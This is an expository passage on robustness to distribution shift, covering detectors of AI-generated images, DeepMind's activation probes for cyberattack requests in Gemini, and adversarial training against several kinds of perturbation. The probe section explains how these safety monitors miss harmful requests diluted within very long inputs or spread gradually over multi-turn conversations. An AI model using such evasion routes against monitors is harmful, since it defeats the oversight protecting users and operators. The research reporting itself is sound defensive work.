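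The team also varied the number of object categories in the ProGAN pictures. Average precision rose from 81.3% with two categories to 91.4% with 16, then levelled off at 90.8% with 20. Each category added 36,000 pictures, so variety and the number of pictures increased together.

The scores on unseen generators were high for a specialist, but all 11 generators shared a basic design, in which a convolutional network builds a picture by repeatedly enlarging a smaller one. Wang and colleagues suggested that such generators share systematic flaws. They considered training on one generator the hardest version of the problem and expected training on a mixture to make it easier.

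### Training on thousands of generators

Park and Owens (2024) tried that on a large scale in *Community Forensics*. They downloaded 4,763 generators from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and made about 400 pictures with each. All of these generators appear to be latent diffusion models, which start from random noise in a compressed form of the picture and remove it step by step. They added 19 generators of other designs and kept another 21 for testing, 11 of them commercial. The training set had 2.7 million generated pictures and as many real ones.

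To isolate the effect of variety, Park and Owens kept the training set at 100,000 pictures and varied the number of downloaded generators that produced them from 3 to 3,333, with ten random selections of generators for each number. The detector improved steadily as the number of generators rose, though the gains began to flatten beyond about 1,000. At 3,333 generators, each contributed at most 30 pictures, so a few pictures per generator were apparently enough, much as two hours of driving per place were enough for the pavement robots. The improvement was largest on generators with a different design from any in the training set, such as GANs, the family that ProGAN belongs to. Park and Owens plot these results but do not give the values.

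In a second comparison, a detector trained on 1,000 randomly chosen generators beat one trained on the ten most downloaded, whatever the number of pictures. The difference was larger in accuracy than in average precision. Unlike average precision, accuracy depends on where the detector puts the threshold between real and fake. Training on more varied generators may therefore help mostly with placing the threshold, which the sensor classifier also had trouble with.

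The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of detectors trained on four collections. GenImage's own test pictures come from the same generators as its training pictures. Wang and colleagues trained their detector on generated pictures from ProGAN alone.

| Training data | GenImage test | 21 unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| GenImage (8 generators) | 99.0 | 81.8 |
| RED140 (140 generators) | 67.4 | 56.2 |
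| *Community Forensics* | 95.7 | 89.2 |

If the GenImage detector counts as the specialist, mixed training gained 7.4 points on the unseen generators and lost 3.3 on GenImage's own. The RED140 row suggests that the number of generators alone is a poor guide to performance. RED140 has over 17 times as many generators as GenImage but only a tenth as many pictures, and its detector did far worse on the unseen generators. The detectors also differ in design and input size, so the table can't separate the causes. Park and Owens consider their own error rates too high for many critical uses.

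Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, found that detectors first improved as generators were added and then got worse. They kept 8,000 generated and 8,000 real pictures while raising the number of generators from one to eight, and also used a dataset covering thousands of generators. They explain the decline by the variance of pooled data, which is the average variance within each source plus the variance between the sources' averages. As generators were added, the generated pictures spread out and began to overlap with the real ones, whose spread stayed constant. Pooling the sensor's two offsets widened each class in the same way.

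The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The damage was worst for detectors that can't learn new traces because they keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a final layer on top. Park and Owens trained the whole network, and their results also got consistently worse when they froze the pretrained part. Qin and colleagues' remedy adjusts the pretrained network slightly and describes every picture as a blend of a few typical patterns. It averaged 90.4% accuracy over six benchmarks.

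### Generators released in 2025 and 2026

New generators appear every few months, and old detectors miss most of their pictures. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, collected pictures from 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026, and matched them with as many real ones. They ran 15 published detectors without further training, and the best reached 55.4% accuracy. The ProGAN detector of 2019 correctly classified 96.2% of the real pictures but only 9.4% of the fakes. A poorly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because average precision was also close to chance.

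Ding and colleagues then retrained each design on 12,660 pictures from the new collection, covering all 26 generators, and tested it on the rest of that collection and on two outside collections. LTD and MAFDNet are recent designs, and Ding and colleagues developed MAFDNet themselves.

| Design | As published | Retrained, same 26 generators | Retrained, DailyBench | Retrained, Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
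| Wang and colleagues | 52.8 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| LTD | 50.0 | 87.1 | 51.9 | 66.3 |
| MAFDNet | not applicable | 88.5 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

The third column measures accuracy on seen conditions. The last two columns, where accuracy drops by 17 to 35 points, better indicate how the detectors would do on the next generator. Some of the drop probably comes from the real photographs, which also differ in the outside collections. The direction of the errors changed too. Before retraining, LTD caught 3.7% of the fakes. After retraining, it caught 94.0% of the fakes in DailyBench but recognised only 9.9% of the real pictures, so it called almost everything fake. On Treasure-37 it still ranked pictures fairly well, with an average precision of 80.1%, and much of its error there came from the threshold.

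Even on familiar generators, MAFDNet's average precision ranged from 99.9% on GPT-Image-1.5 to 83.5% on ERNIE-Image. Its overall figure of 94.9% therefore overstates how well it would do against a forger who chose ERNIE-Image.

Results elsewhere are better. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested detectors on 33 generators, 14 of them released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. It reports AUC, the same measure as the mental-load study's AUROC, multiplied by 100. Scores were slightly lower on the newer generators. The best method averaged 96.1 on all 33 and 93.4 on the 14 newest, while its strongest rival fell from 91.6 to 88.8. These averages can hide poor scores on individual generators.

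Pretraining may explain some of the better results. *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2025) found that simple classifiers built on recent general-purpose image models, such as DINOv3, exceeded 90% accuracy on a collection of convincing fakes that most specialised detectors failed on. The recent web pictures used in pretraining probably include many machine-made ones, so these fakes may not have been an unseen condition.

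Training on a single well-chosen generator can also prepare a detector for generators it has never seen. *DF26* (2026), a benchmark of fake videos, reports a mean AUROC of 72.7 for the best existing detector, where 50 is chance. After retraining on videos from one recent open-source generator, a detector scored at least 93.1 on three commercial generators it had never seen. Training on one generator transferred poorly for scientific figures. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on figures from Nano Banana, Google's image generator, scored 97.57% on those and 28.40% on figures from OpenAI's GPT. Training on both generators raised the average to 95.58%, but there was no third generator on which to test whether the mixture had prepared the detector for a new one.

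### Probes that read a language model's activations

Companies that offer language models also want to detect requests for help with harmful acts. A second language model can check every request, but that is expensive. An activation probe is a much cheaper classifier that flags requests based on the main model's activations, the lists of numbers the model already computes for each token (a word or piece of a word).

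Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Input length was the operating condition that caused the most trouble. They trained mostly on short inputs, under 10,000 tokens for the harmful ones, and tested on inputs that could approach a million tokens. The table gives error rates in per cent.

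| Probe | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmful short inputs missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, short training inputs | 99.13 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 6.18 |
| Attention, short training inputs | 87.88 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 3.53 |
| Redesigned, short training inputs | 3.03 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 2.64 |
| Attention, short and long training inputs | 1.34 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 2.38 |

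The linear probe gives every token a score and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request contains 100 tokens that score 10 each, and all the harmless tokens around it score −1. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the average is (1,000 − 900)/1,000 = 0.1, which is above zero, so the probe flags the input. In an input of a million tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses the request. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but a million harmless tokens with small weights can still outweigh 100 suspicious tokens with large weights.

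The redesigned probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average as its score, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the score. Taking a maximum risks false positives, because a longer input has more windows that might score high by accident. One variant that used maxima in a different way caught every harmful long input but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

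Measured against an attention probe trained on long inputs, the ordinary attention probe had a gap of 86.5 points on harmful long inputs, and the redesigned one had a gap of 1.7. The new architecture therefore closed about 98% of the gap without any long training inputs. Adding long inputs to the training data did slightly better but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

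The redesign reduced the overall error by 0.9 points and the long inputs reduced it by 1.2. Both gains look small because the overall error averages over many kinds of input and weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed harmful requests. A probe that missed 88% of harmful long inputs still had an overall error of 3.53%. The weighting makes sense for a service where nearly all requests are harmless, but the average hides a failure that users can cause by writing long inputs.

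The redesigned probe was not trained on long inputs, but its designers knew about them and built in the assumption that a short passage can be enough to classify an input. That assumption is right for this shift but might not help with another. The probe still missed 26% of harmful requests that emerged gradually over several turns of a conversation, even though its training data included 41 such conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Their evidence for the need for varied data is the one comparison with long inputs, and they did not train the redesigned probe on long inputs to see whether the gains from architecture and data add up.

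The team trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. The redesign beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99% of simulated repetitions of this procedure, but its advantage over other new designs was less consistent. On public datasets where training and test data came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any other probe.

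When the probe passed only its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Like Dodge and Karam's gating network, this system picks a classifier for each input, but it does so based on the first classifier's confidence instead of the condition. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

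### Why robustness to one kind of change can exclude another

An opponent can also alter the input itself, for example by making tiny changes to a photograph that people barely notice but that can make a network mislabel it. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a program searches for the most damaging change to each training picture and the network learns to label the altered picture correctly. Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise training was a related but milder method.

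The opponent can change an image only within set limits, and different limits allow different kinds of change. A spread change can alter every pixel, but each only slightly (an ℓ∞ limit). A concentrated change is limited in total, so it can alter a few pixels a lot (an ℓ1 limit). Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one simple problem no classifier can withstand both.

In their problem, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives one strong feature, which equals the label with a high probability, say 95%. It also receives *d* weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of *η* times the label, where *η* is tiny. With *d* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.02, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 50.8% of the time. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the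 label 97.7% of the time.

A spread change of 2*η* = 0.04 per feature barely affects the strong feature, but it flips the sign of every weak feature's mean, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. A concentrated change with a total of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 without changing the weak ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time under the spread change and 5% under the concentrated one. For one that uses only the weak features, the figures are 2.3% and 97.7%.

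No cleverer classifier escapes. Consider an input whose strong feature looks like +1 and whose weak features look like −1. It can come from the label +1 after a spread change or from the label −1 after a concentrated change, and the two cases are identical in every feature. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier answers +1 to such an input, and *q* the probability that it answers +1 to the reverse combination. Then

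accuracy under the spread change = ½(1 + *p* − *q*),

accuracy under the concentrated change = ½(1 + *q* − *p*).

The two accuracies always add up to 1, so their average is 50%, the same as a classifier gets by answering +1 every time. An opponent may have more effective changes available within the same limits, so the true accuracies may be lower but not higher.

The sensor had a similar conflict, but adding a second output that reported the offset removed it. Here, nothing in the input reveals which change the opponent made. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their problem is much simpler than real data, so their proof doesn't show that the conflict is inevitable for photographs.

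### Training against two kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh then measured the conflict on small photographs in ten classes. The spread change could move each pixel value by up to 4 of 255 brightness steps, and the concentrated change could move the 3,072 values by up to 2,000 steps in total. They trained two specialists and two mixed networks. One mixed network learned from both changes to every picture, and the other learned only from the more damaging change to each picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

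| Trained against | Unaltered pictures | Spread change | Concentrated change | Worse change for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spread change | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Concentrated change | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| The more damaging one | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The better mixed network scored 5.3 and 3.7 points below the specialists on their own kinds of change, but in the worst case it beat the better specialist by 8 points. It fell about 5 points short of the 66.2% that would have been possible without conflict. The conflict therefore exists for these photographs but is far milder than in the proof.

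The network scored only 1.4 points lower when the opponent could choose a change for each picture than it did under the concentrated change alone. Most pictures that fail under one change also fail under the other, so this is close to the favourable version of the office, street and factory example.

With handwritten digits and three kinds of change, mixing worked much worse. The specialists scored between 71.8% and 91.1% on their own kinds, while the best mixed network scored 52.4% in the worst case. This was partly because training flattened the slope of the network's error, which the search program used in training follows, so the program could not find damaging changes that existed. Measured accuracy against an opponent is always an upper estimate, since a better search may find more failures. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) raised the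 same concern about some of Tramèr and Boneh's other scores, which might fall if the search restarted from several random points.

In some cases a network can also identify the kind of change and still fail to use that information. Rotating a small photograph leaves black corners, so a simple rule could send pictures with black corners to a specialist for rotation and the rest to a specialist for spread changes. That rule would average about 77%, while the best mixed network averaged 73.0%. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the gap comes from a limitation of adversarial training itself.

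### Kinds of change absent from training

A network trained on several kinds of change may withstand each one separately but still fail on a blend of them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a small rotation with a weakened spread change, keeping the total within the same limit. Worst-case accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on the photographs and from 83.8% to 62.6% on the digits. Blending spread and concentrated changes did less damage, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

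Robustness to familiar attacks overstates robustness to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested several kinds of change on ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist deliberate changes. Their accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across the kinds, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case, than on the spread change alone. Networks trained against spread changes were consistently weakest against concentrated ones, as Tramèr and Boneh's specialist was.

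A stricter test is to leave an entire kind of attack out of training. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four network intrusion detectors this way, leaving out one family of attacks at a time. With false alarms limited to 1%, the detectors' catch rates were 23.5 to 71.8 percentage points higher on familiar attacks with small deliberate changes than on the unseen families. The gap was smallest for a random forest, which is not a neural network, and largest for a transformer.

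*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, a 2025 paper, proposes updating an already robust network as new kinds of attack appear, instead of trying to prepare it for every attack in advance. The defender needs examples of a new attack before the update can begin, and the network stays exposed until the update is finished.
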